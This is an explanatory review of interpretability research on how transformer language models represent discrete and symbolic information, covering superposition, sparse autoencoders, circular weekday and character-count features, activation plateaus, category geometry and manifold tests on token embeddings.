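# Discrete and Symbolic Representations in Transformer Models: How Interpretability Research Finds and Tests Them

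## What a transformer represents, and the shapes researchers expect

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It turns a sequence of symbols into lists of numbers, changes those lists step by step, and ends with a score for every symbol that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights until the scores predict the next symbol well. Nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers should mean, so interpretability research tries to work out what they mean after training.

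A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers usually describe what they find geometrically, as directions, planes or smooth curves. Some of what transformers learn looks different, at least on paper. For example, clock arithmetic has a fixed number of elements and exact rules for combining them, and a variable in a program holds one value or another. Representations of this kind are discrete, meaning they take a limited number of separate values with nothing meaningful between them. Some are also symbolic, meaning the network builds them from reusable elements that can fill different roles.

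### One input through a small transformer

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer small enough to draw in full. Its vocabulary has twelve tokens (the units a transformer reads): the integers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The vectors it passes from step to step have only two entries. The task's only rule is that the token after a plus sign must be the most recent even number. For example, the input 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + should be followed by 6.

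The network begins by looking up a learned vector for each token, the token embedding, and adding a second learned vector for the token's position. In the trained network, the even numbers are well apart from each other, the odd numbers bunch together, and the plus sign is far from both. The odd numbers' bunching makes sense because the rule never requires the network to distinguish between them. The position vectors form a rough ladder, and adding them gives each token eight slightly shifted versions, one per position.

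Attention then moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. For the final plus sign, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key at every position so far. A dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The network rescales these dot products and converts them into weights that add up to one. Keys of even numbers score higher against the plus sign's query than keys of odd numbers, and later keys score higher than earlier ones, so the 6 receives the most weight. The output of attention is the weighted sum of the values, which here is close to the value vector for 6.

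The network adds that output to the vector already at the position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that treats each position separately, computes another vector from the result, and the network adds that too. In symbols, with e for the combined embedding at a position:

z = e + attention output
h = z + MLP(z)
logits = W·h + b

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Larger transformers repeat the same two additions over many layers. The logits are the output scores, one per token, and a final step converts them into probabilities. Since everything here is two-dimensional, the last steps can be seen as movement in a plane. The lower half of the plane contains a separate zone for each even number. The plus sign's embedding starts in that half, and attention's output moves it into the zone for 6.

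Over 20,000 training steps, the error rate at positions where the rule applies fell from about 90% to nearly zero. Mahajne and Moldwin analysed only one network, trained from one random start, so it is unclear how much of this layout a second run would reproduce.

### Features as directions

An activation is the vector a network holds at one point of its computation for one input. In a large language model, this vector has thousands of entries. There is little reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to mean anything, because every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. As explained in an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, one could therefore transform the whole space, change the matrices to match, and get a network that behaves identically with different coordinates.

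Researchers look for directions in activation space that correspond to features, which are properties of the input that the network encodes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Interventions also provide evidence. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, describes how Anthropic added a "Golden Gate Bridge" vector to one of its models' internal representation of every word, and the model then brought up the bridge whatever the question.

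The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) splits it into two claims. The first is that every feature lies along a line, and the second is that an activation is a sum of a few features from a large set. Either claim can fail without the other, and the days of the week, discussed below, challenge only the first.

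Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored extra features along directions that overlapped, since a two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles.

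Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature active at strength 1 then produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. The network can remove this by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, though this also lowers the true reading. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, that feature's reading is 0.62, and the same correction leaves a false signal behind. Such collisions are uncommon when features are rare, so the space saved can be worth the occasional error.

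A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this compression. It is a second model, trained on the activations of the first, that approximates each activation x as

x ≈ D·ReLU(E·x)

Here E computes a strength for each entry in a long learned list of directions, ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and D adds up the directions in proportion to the remaining strengths. Training penalises both approximation error and the use of many directions at once, so each activation is approximated by a weighted sum of a few directions. In a comment published alongside the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge report that an SAE trained on artificial data with known features recovered directions almost identical to the true ones. Results on real language models can't be checked this way, because their true features aren't known. An SAE also relies on the assumption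 that features are single directions, which may fit curved or discrete structure poorly.

Superposition has been the main explanation for why individual MLP neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things, but that explanation is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the best-known cases came from architectural problems and weak tools, and that apparently unrelated triggers are often offshoots of one concept. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Separately, Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. These results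 concern neurons and do not settle whether the residual stream carries more features than it has dimensions, which is the sense of superposition that matters here.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features do not fit on a line. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions that pointed in similar ways and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models, one group placed the days of the week around a circle, in order. With the days numbered 0 to 6, day a sits near the point

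(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

A circle takes up two dimensions, but so do two unrelated one-dimensional features, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell them apart. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog. The circle cannot be split into independent parts because fixing the horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions. Real activations satisfy these definitions only approximately, so they measure degrees of reducibility, and the circle of days scored among the less reducible groups. The circle is still linear in a broad sense, since it lies in a flat plane within the activation space.

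A model's activations can contain a circle that the model doesn't use. Researchers usually test for use with activation patching, a causal intervention that replaces part of the network's internal state to see how the output changes. For example, they run the network on "two days from Monday" and "two days from Thursday", then copy an activation from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Saturday, the copied activation carried the information about the starting day.

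Engels and colleagues used a stricter variant. They moved only the position on the circle to that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average so that the model couldn't use information about the original day stored elsewhere in it. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B (another open model), this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and found that the predicted day depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that the circle takes part in the computation, although Mistral answered only 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama only 29.

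The circle is a manifold. Informally, a manifold is a space that, close up, looks like flat space of the same dimension around every point. Any short enough arc of a circle looks like a piece of a straight line. A figure eight is not a manifold, because four branches meet at the crossing however closely one looks.

When a feature is continuous, whether an edit to an activation follows the manifold can affect the model's output. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a network trained to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The network's activations for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along a curve fitted to these points, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two of the points, the images in between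 were garbled.

Weekdays are a less clear case. The activations for the seven day names cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. But when Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", the activations shifted towards Monday and Wednesday respectively. So the model can use the space between the corners to represent time of day. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so the claim that activations lie on a manifold is not very informative without further conditions.

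The arithmetic of weekdays does not involve the space between the corners at all. It is addition modulo 7: add two numbers from 0 to 6, and subtract 7 if the result is 7 or more. If Monday is 0, then Saturday is 5, and four days after Saturday is 5 + 4 = 9, which becomes 2, or Wednesday. These seven numbers form a finite group, which is a finite set with an operation that obeys the following rules:

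- Combining any two elements gives another element of the set.
- The operation is associative, so (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c).
- There is an identity element that changes nothing, here 0.
- Every element has an inverse that brings it back to the identity. The inverse of 3 is 4, because 3 + 4 = 7, which becomes 0.

The heptagon's rotations match this group exactly. Adding b days corresponds to rotating by b sevenths of a full turn, and adding seven days returns to the start. But the group has only seven elements, and a purely algebraic task gives no meaning to "day two and a half".

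### Two expectations about symbolic tasks

Should we expect the geometric descriptions above to explain a network whose whole task consists of separate symbols and exact rules?

Some researchers expect that a geometric description will always be available, because the network computes only with vectors. Goodfire holds a strong form of this view, calling geometric structures "the data structures of neural networks". As one piece of evidence, its *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) reports an addition module inside Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give a more formal argument in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They start from the fact that transformers pass information through matrices, and prove that any feature a matrix can read out must occupy a subspace that stays the same in every context. The proof is sound but depends on a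 strong assumption, that the feature is linearly readable. It also doesn't establish whether the values inside the subspace are arranged as a circle, a line or scattered points.

Researchers also expect that an available description may fail to explain the computation. GPT-2 has a clear circle of weekdays, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, when naming the same day every time would have scored 7. Saurez and colleagues trained a transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its final matrix with an MLP. In some runs the network reached about 95% accuracy with no circle in its embeddings, while a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the same activations) reached only about 20%. The probe succeeded in the runs that did develop the circular structure. Saurez and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, since the MLP removed the need for a linear layout.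 The experiment also shows that a network can do exact arithmetic without the shape researchers would look for first, though it does not rule out some other geometric account of those runs.

The two expectations are compatible, as the plus-sign network shows. "Copy the most recent even number" fully states its rule, and would still be true if training had put the zones for 4 and 6 elsewhere in the plane. The coordinates explain how this network carries out the rule, and they should help predict what happens when someone moves an activation partway from one zone to another. For networks that learn groups, variables or machine states, the question is which of these descriptions predicts the effect of an intervention, and whether the geometry improves the prediction once the rule is known.

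## What makes a representation discrete

Researchers call a representation discrete for at least four reasons. The inputs may be finite in number, the activations may gather in separate clusters, a feature may be either on or off, or the network may respond in steps. These properties often occur together, but none implies the others, so each must be measured separately.

### Four meanings of "discrete"

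A made-up network helps to separate them. It takes a temperature, stores it in an activation, and sets the power of a heater.

A variable has finite inputs if it can take only a limited number of values. Suppose a network controls a heater using a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees between 0 and 40. The network can store the 41 possible readings as evenly spaced points on a line and set the heater's power in proportion, in which case only the inputs are discrete. Every language model has a finite vocabulary, so we learn little about its representations just from knowing that its inputs are finite.

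Activations form clusters if they gather in groups with little or nothing between them. To measure this, one compares distances within groups to distances between groups, over many natural inputs. Now let the thermometer report exact values, but suppose every reading comes either from a fridge near 4 degrees or from a living room near 20. The activations form two clusters, yet the gap only reflects where the thermometer has been. In a cellar at 12 degrees, the network would produce a sensible intermediate power. (Some networks include a codebook, which forces each activation to be one of a fixed list of vectors, and there the clusters come from the design.)

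A feature is binary if its strength takes only two values. A histogram of its strengths should then show two narrow peaks, and variation within a peak should not affect the output. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 above freezing and 0 below, while the other entries vary smoothly and widely with temperature. The activations as a whole need not form clusters, even though that entry is binary. The next layer can also respond to intermediate values of the entry. If it just multiplies the entry by a weight, setting the entry to 0.5 has half the effect of setting it to 1.

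Finally, a network responds in steps if small changes to an activation barely affect the output until they cross a boundary, where the output changes sharply. Researchers can measure this by changing an activation gradually and recording the output. For example, a network could store the exact temperature on a continuous scale and still respond in steps, if a later layer turns a heater fully on below 18 degrees and off otherwise. Moving the stored value from 10 to 15 would leave the heater on, while moving it from 17.9 to 18.1 would turn it off.

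*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) points out that a single unit can be graded or nearly on-off, depending on its inputs. The sigmoid, a common S-shaped function in neural networks, varies smoothly for inputs near zero and stays close to 0 or 1 for inputs far from zero. Boleda reviews evidence that language models handle much of grammar in a "near-discrete" way. For example, changing one neuron in a translation network turned a French verb from the past tense ("a appuyé") to the present ("appuie"). In BERT, an older language model, one attention head links possessives to their nouns so sharply that "its" attends to "plant" across five intervening tokens.

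However, Boleda counts a representation as near-discrete if a small part of the network is causally involved in one interpretable piece of linguistic information. A neuron could meet this criterion while its activation varied smoothly. The French verb also has to be in one tense or another, so the output would switch tense at some point even if the neuron were graded.

### Algebraic, symbolic and non-manifold representations

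A representation is algebraic if its arrangement mirrors an operation on the things it represents. The heptagon of weekdays can be both discrete and algebraic. Rotations of a circle through any angle are algebraic but continuous, while a list such as mammal, bird and fish is discrete but has no operation to mirror.

Symbolic representations reuse their elements, but discrete representations don't have to. If a network stored "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as two unrelated codes, its representation would be discrete but not symbolic, because the codes would not reuse elements for the words the sentences share. A network could also have a reusable variable for temperature that is not discrete because it can hold any real number.

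A representation can be continuous without being a manifold, like the figure eight. A finite set of separate points is a manifold of dimension zero, so evidence that a representation is discrete is not evidence against it being a manifold.

### Twelve points on a circle

Suppose a network represents the months as twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with month k at

(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12))

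The twelve months are a finite set of inputs, but whether their activations form clusters depends on the noise. Neighbouring points are about 0.52 apart. If the activations for each month typically vary by 0.05, there are twelve tight groups, but if they vary by 0.3, the groups merge into a ring.

Whether the features are on or off depends on what the next layer reads. The horizontal coordinate takes seven different values, so it is graded. But a neuron in the next layer could compute

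ReLU(x·m − 0.87)

where x is the activation and m is the point for March. The result is positive for March and zero for every other month. Twelve such neurons would give the network twelve on/off features without moving any of the points.

Whether the representation is discrete therefore depends on whether later layers can use the points between the twelve months. Two networks could have identical activations for the months themselves and still differ in this respect. Halfway along the arc from March to April, the neurons for both months would respond at about three quarters of their usual strength. If later layers use the circle to estimate the length of the day, this point could give a sensible answer for the turn of the month, and the circle would be working as a continuous scale. If they use it to look up the number of days in the month, any answer between March's 31 and April's 30 would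 be wrong.

This test works better on a quantity with meaningful intermediate values, because an output that gives March and April equal probability might only reflect uncertainty between two separate options. Natural inputs that fall between the points also help, such as the phrases about early and late Tuesday that Engels and colleagues gave to Mistral.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

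Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, represents character counts, which are whole numbers, as points on a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how the model predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. To do this well, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the maximum width implied by earlier lines, and the length of the next word. None of these numbers appears in the input, which consists only of tokens.

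The researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks, and inserted new ones between words for line widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

The first search for features used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with ten million learned directions. Ten features tracked the number of characters since the last line break. Each feature's activation rose and fell gradually over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlapped, so two features were active for most counts, and the ranges widened as the count grew.

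Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Activations rebuilt from only the ten features traced nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' own directions. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which shows that the activations move steadily along some direction as the count increases. The counts need not lie on a straight line, because the curve can bend in the other dimensions.

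A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise between two other ways of keeping 150 counts distinguishable. A straight line would require some very long vectors, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing: as two counts move apart, their similarity falls, becomes negative, and then rises again.

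Several attention heads in the first two layers compute the character count together. Roughly speaking, each head estimates the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The sum of their outputs has more curvature than any one head could produce.

The curve also allows the model to compare two counts. Let cᵢ be the vector for a current count of i, and let wₖ be the vector for a line width of k, which the model holds at the line-break tokens. An attention head scores the pair as

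score(i, k) = (Q·cᵢ) · (K·wₖ)

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. In some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the score is highest when k is slightly larger than i. Such a head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. If each number were just a distance along a line from zero, the score would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak where the numbers match.

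A single boundary head might give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses about three per layer, each with a different offset. Their summed output separates all the relevant values. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The line should break when the next word is longer than the space remaining, and a flat boundary separates those cases from the rest. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

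To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers deleted the count subspace from an early layer. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also edited the count in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, where the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. They swapped in the average activation for a different count c:

new activation = old activation − mean(42) + mean(c)

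They made this edit in three early layers, with a matching edit at the previous token. Editing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model predicted a line break.

They also used their account of the mechanism to construct a misleading input. In files that record code changes, the string @@ can mark a place where counting should restart. When the researchers inserted it into the prompt without changing the line's length, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to @@, which disrupted the line-break prediction. Of 180 two-character strings, most had only a moderate effect, and most of those that seriously disrupted the prediction were related to code or delimiters. This is good evidence that the heads matter, since few people would have guessed the effect from the model's ordinary behaviour.

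### Features or a curve?

Gurnee and colleagues describe the discrete features and the curve as "dual lenses on the same underlying object". This seems right as a description of the stored count, since the ten features reproduce the curve almost exactly. But for some predictions, one description is more useful than the other.

The curve explains relations between counts that a list of features does not, such as ringing, and why one rotation works at every line width. It also helped the researchers correctly predict, after finding one boundary head, that they would find others, because a single head's output could not bend enough. The same mechanism can be written out as interactions between features, but the result is a long table, a burden that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

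The features, however, capture distinctions that the averaged curve does not show. Three responded to counts of about 20 to 45, but one did so in lines of any width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the line's end. Features are also useful before anyone knows which variable to look for. The researchers first tried probing and patching without features and made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities.

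It is less clear whether the division into ten ranges comes from the model or from the crosscoder. Crosscoders of different sizes found similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the division is in some sense canonical. But the crosscoders' shared training method might produce the similarity. The case that the division comes from the model would be stronger if the model treated the middle of a range differently from its edges.

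An intervention could further separate the two readings by giving later layers the average of the vectors for counts 30 and 90. If the representation is a list of features, this average contains both sets of features at reduced strength, so later layers might respond as if both counts were partly present. If the representation is a curve, the average lies off it, and the model should estimate whichever count is nearest, with less confidence. The experiment swapped in average vectors for whole counts, and both readings explain those swaps equally well.

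The count is discrete in only one of the four senses, which is that its inputs are finite. Probes trained to tell the 150 counts apart had a typical error of about five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts overlap. The features are graded, and so is each boundary head's response to the distance from the end of the line. Only the final choice between a word and a line break resembles an abrupt step.

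### Stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked directly for stepped responses in GPT-2. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, they found that changing an early activation had little effect on later layers until the change reached a certain size. They called the range with little effect an activation plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended this to OLMo and Qwen2, two families of open models, at sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer. Then they ran the first prompt again with A replaced by

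A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved.

Janiak and colleagues gradually changed the smallest Qwen2 model's activations from those for one prompt to those for another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output barely changed at first, jumped, and then barely changed again. Between two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. They interpret this to mean that activations fall into stable regions, with dissimilar prompts in different regions and similar prompts in the same one. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

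The regions also seem to be large. Part of each MLP acts as a set of gates, and the pattern of which gates are on or off divides activation space into many small polytopes (flat-sided pieces). Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign, but the output appeared to jump only once.

The claim about similar prompts is weaker. Janiak and colleagues divided each curve by its total change, so a straight line could reflect steady movement within a region or just a small total change. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

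Later work suggests that the jumps don't come from a single switch. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Large, the jumps become sharper with each layer between the edit and the measurement. Holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference, while holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus. Some prompt pairs showed no plateau. Plateaus also depend on the starting activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found none around artificial activations assembled from SAE features.

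If a network stores features in superposition, it might benefit from suppressing small errors while still responding to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by pushing activations along two directions, separately and in mixtures. They fitted the points where the plateau ends to

(x/a)^p + (y/b)^p = 1

Here x and y are the amounts of push along the two directions, and a and b are the amounts at which the plateau ends along each direction alone. With p = 2 the boundary is an ellipse, and the pure directions have no special status. With a larger p, a mixture has to be pushed further than a pure direction before the output changes.

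The median p was about 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and about 2.0 for random directions. The result for contrasting prompts held in six models, including one from the Gemma family, which Janiak and colleagues had reported as an exception to their findings. But the effect is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to go only about 5% further than either one alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the measured effect is probably an underestimate because their directions only approximate the model's true features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4.

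None of this shows that the underlying representation is discrete. A straight line between two real activations may pass through activations that no real text produces. If real activations lay on a smooth surface and later layers moved stray points back onto it, the output would be stable against pushes off the surface but could still change smoothly along it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention this alternative explanation. Ruling it out would require comparing straight paths with paths that follow the surface.

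### Categories as corners of a simplex

Word categories look like a natural case of on/off features, since a dog is a mammal and a trout is not. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied them in the unembedding vectors, which a model multiplies with its final activation to get the logits. They first rescaled the vectors so that the vocabulary as a whole had equal spread in every direction, a step known as whitening. In their theory, an ideal vector v for "animal" satisfies

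v·g(word) = b for every animal word
v·g(word) = 0 for every other word

where g(word) is the whitened vector and b is a positive constant. In other words, "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog" is.

*Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, by Park, Choe and colleagues, represents a category with several members, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a shape with one corner per member. The shape is a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of corners, if each possible mix of probabilities over the members occurs in some context. The theory therefore combines on/off membership with continuous uncertainty about which member comes next. It also predicts that the difference between a child category's vector and its parent's, such as mammal minus animal, is perpendicular to the parent's vector.

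Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that organises English words into a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and held out the rest for testing. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. In Gemma, the held-out nouns scored close to 1 and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

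They also added the plant-to-animal direction to Gemma's final activation. This shifted the logit difference between animal and plant words by 5.1 on average, and the difference between reptile and mammal words by −0.06. The second shift varied considerably across word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Each shift is the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two unembedding vectors, so it is the same in every context and proportional to the size of the added vector. It gives no evidence about how earlier layers use categories.

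The main objection is that the shapes appear almost everywhere. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* repeated the analysis with categories of random, unrelated objects and found simplices there too. The same geometry appeared with an untrained unembedding matrix. Joy and sadness came out roughly perpendicular, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma's, two random vectors are already nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that is typically only about 0.02. Whitening brings the words' vectors even closer to perpendicular.

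The objection seems right about simplices. Any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and the same holds for more points in more dimensions, so we learn little about a model by finding a simplex. The objection applies less to the results on held-out words, which disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. When they re-estimated parent and child categories from separately chosen samples of words, the perpendicular relation held for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones, where the cosines were around −0.2. So the unembedding vectors do carry information about categories, though the simplices are weak evidence of it.

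The original method covers only the final layer and concepts that fit in a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the hierarchy, which is that words close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. From this they prove that the main directions of variation in an idealised word-vector model first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones. They find the same pattern in word2vec, an older method that learns vectors from neighbouring words, and in Gemma's unembedding vectors.

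They also cite earlier theoretical work in which yes-or-no attributes of words, such as gender, produce parallelograms, while continuous attributes, such as the season of a month, produce circles. If that is right, months can end up on a circle just because of the words that surround them in text, even if no later layer uses the points between them.

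## Embeddings that do not form a manifold

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that data lie near a smooth surface with few dimensions. A model's token embeddings are a finite set of points, so they always form a manifold of dimension zero and also lie on some smooth curve. Researchers therefore have to limit how sharply the surface may bend before they can test the hypothesis on embeddings.

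Mathematicians usually state this limit as a minimum reach. The reach of a set is the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the set has exactly one nearest point in it. A circle's reach is its radius, since the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. Tight bends and separate parts that pass close to each other reduce the reach, and a sharp corner makes it zero.

For a set of separate points, the reach is half the smallest distance between any two. The reach of a curve through thousands of scattered points is not much larger, because the curve must repeatedly pass close to points it has already passed through. Requiring a reach larger than the spacing between tokens therefore rules out both trivial answers and makes the hypothesis falsifiable.

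### Counting neighbours

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, turned this into a statistical test. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of points inside. On a flat sheet, it quadruples the number. In n dimensions, the number of points within a small radius r is roughly

N(r) = K·rⁿ
log N(r) = log K + n·log r

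where K depends on how densely the points lie. A plot of log N(r) against log r is then a straight line with slope n, so the slope around a token gives an estimate of the local dimension there. The test works as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of token embeddings.
2. For each token, count the tokens within radius r, for increasing values of r.
3. Plot the log of the count against the log of the radius, and look for significant changes in slope at radii below an estimate of the reach.
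4. If the slope changes, reject the hypothesis that the embeddings around that token form a manifold with the required reach.
5. If the slope rises, also reject the hypothesis that they form a fiber bundle.

A fiber bundle is, roughly, a surface with the same kind of thickness everywhere. A long, narrow strip, for example, looks two-dimensional at radii smaller than its width and one-dimensional at larger radii, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. Embeddings might form a fiber bundle if each one combined a signal with a little noise. Robinson and colleagues prove that in a fiber bundle the slope cannot rise as the radius grows. They tested for violations at smaller and larger radii separately, with a significance threshold of 0.001.

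Now suppose that the tokens lie on a wide, flat sheet with a tall, thin pole standing on it. The sheet has 100 tokens per unit of area and the pole has 10 per unit of length. For a token on the pole, one unit above the sheet, the counts are:

| Radius | Tokens on the pole | Tokens on the sheet | Total | Slope since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1.0 |
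| 2 | 30 | 942 | 972 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 4,712 | 4,762 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 90 | 19,792 | 19,882 | 2.1 |

The slope starts at 1, jumps once the radius extends past the sheet, and then settles towards 2. Because the slope rises, we would reject both the manifold and fiber bundle hypotheses.

A token on the sheet, one unit from the pole, has about 314 neighbours within radius 1 and 1,274 within radius 2, which gives a slope of 2.02. Even the token at the foot of the pole has a slope of about 1.98 between those radii. The test would probably miss the irregularity in both cases, so we can't infer from a failure to reject that a token's surroundings are smooth. A rejection indicates an irregularity near the token, at about the radius where the slope changes.

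The example also shows why the test can't distinguish a singularity (a place where the set stops being a manifold) from high curvature. If the pole were replaced with a very thin tube that flares smoothly into the sheet, the result would be a two-dimensional manifold everywhere, but the counts at radii larger than the tube's width could be almost identical. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also had to estimate the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens, so if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, tight bends alone may explain some of the rejections.

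### Results for four language models

Robinson and colleagues ran the test on the input embeddings of four open models, all released by 2023. Their rejection counts and median dimension estimates were:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fiber bundle rejected, larger radii | Median dimension, smaller / larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 / 14 |
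| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 108 / 5 |

In principle, one genuine violation is enough to show that the set is not a manifold of the required reach. But the rejections make up only 0.10% to 0.14% of each vocabulary, and a threshold of 0.001 would produce about 0.1% by chance. Robinson and colleagues say that the smallest p-values they report account for multiple testing. If the p-values for individual tokens don't account for it, chance would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Llemma, close to the 68 and 33 they found.

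The most extreme tokens are better evidence. Six Llemma tokens have p-values below 0.00001, while chance alone would produce about 0.3 such tokens on average. Some of the irregularities therefore seem likely to be real, though the counts don't reliably show how many.

Robinson and colleagues also argue that the local dimension varies too much for the embeddings to form a manifold. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in GPT-2 the middle half of the estimates runs from 20 to 531 at smaller radii and from 8 to 32 at larger ones. The estimates at smaller radii are hard to interpret. With a slope of 4,096, Llemma's median, the number of tokens within the radius would grow from one to the entire vocabulary while the radius increased by about a quarter of one percent. Such a slope probably means that many tokens are almost equally far away, and it is weak evidence of a 4,096-dimensional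 surface.

It is also unclear what the irregular tokens have in common. Robinson and colleagues describe the ones in GPT-2 as tokens that can only begin a word, but this is true of about two thirds of the 68 they list. They describe the ones in Pythia as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, but that list includes "psychotic", "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "chairman".

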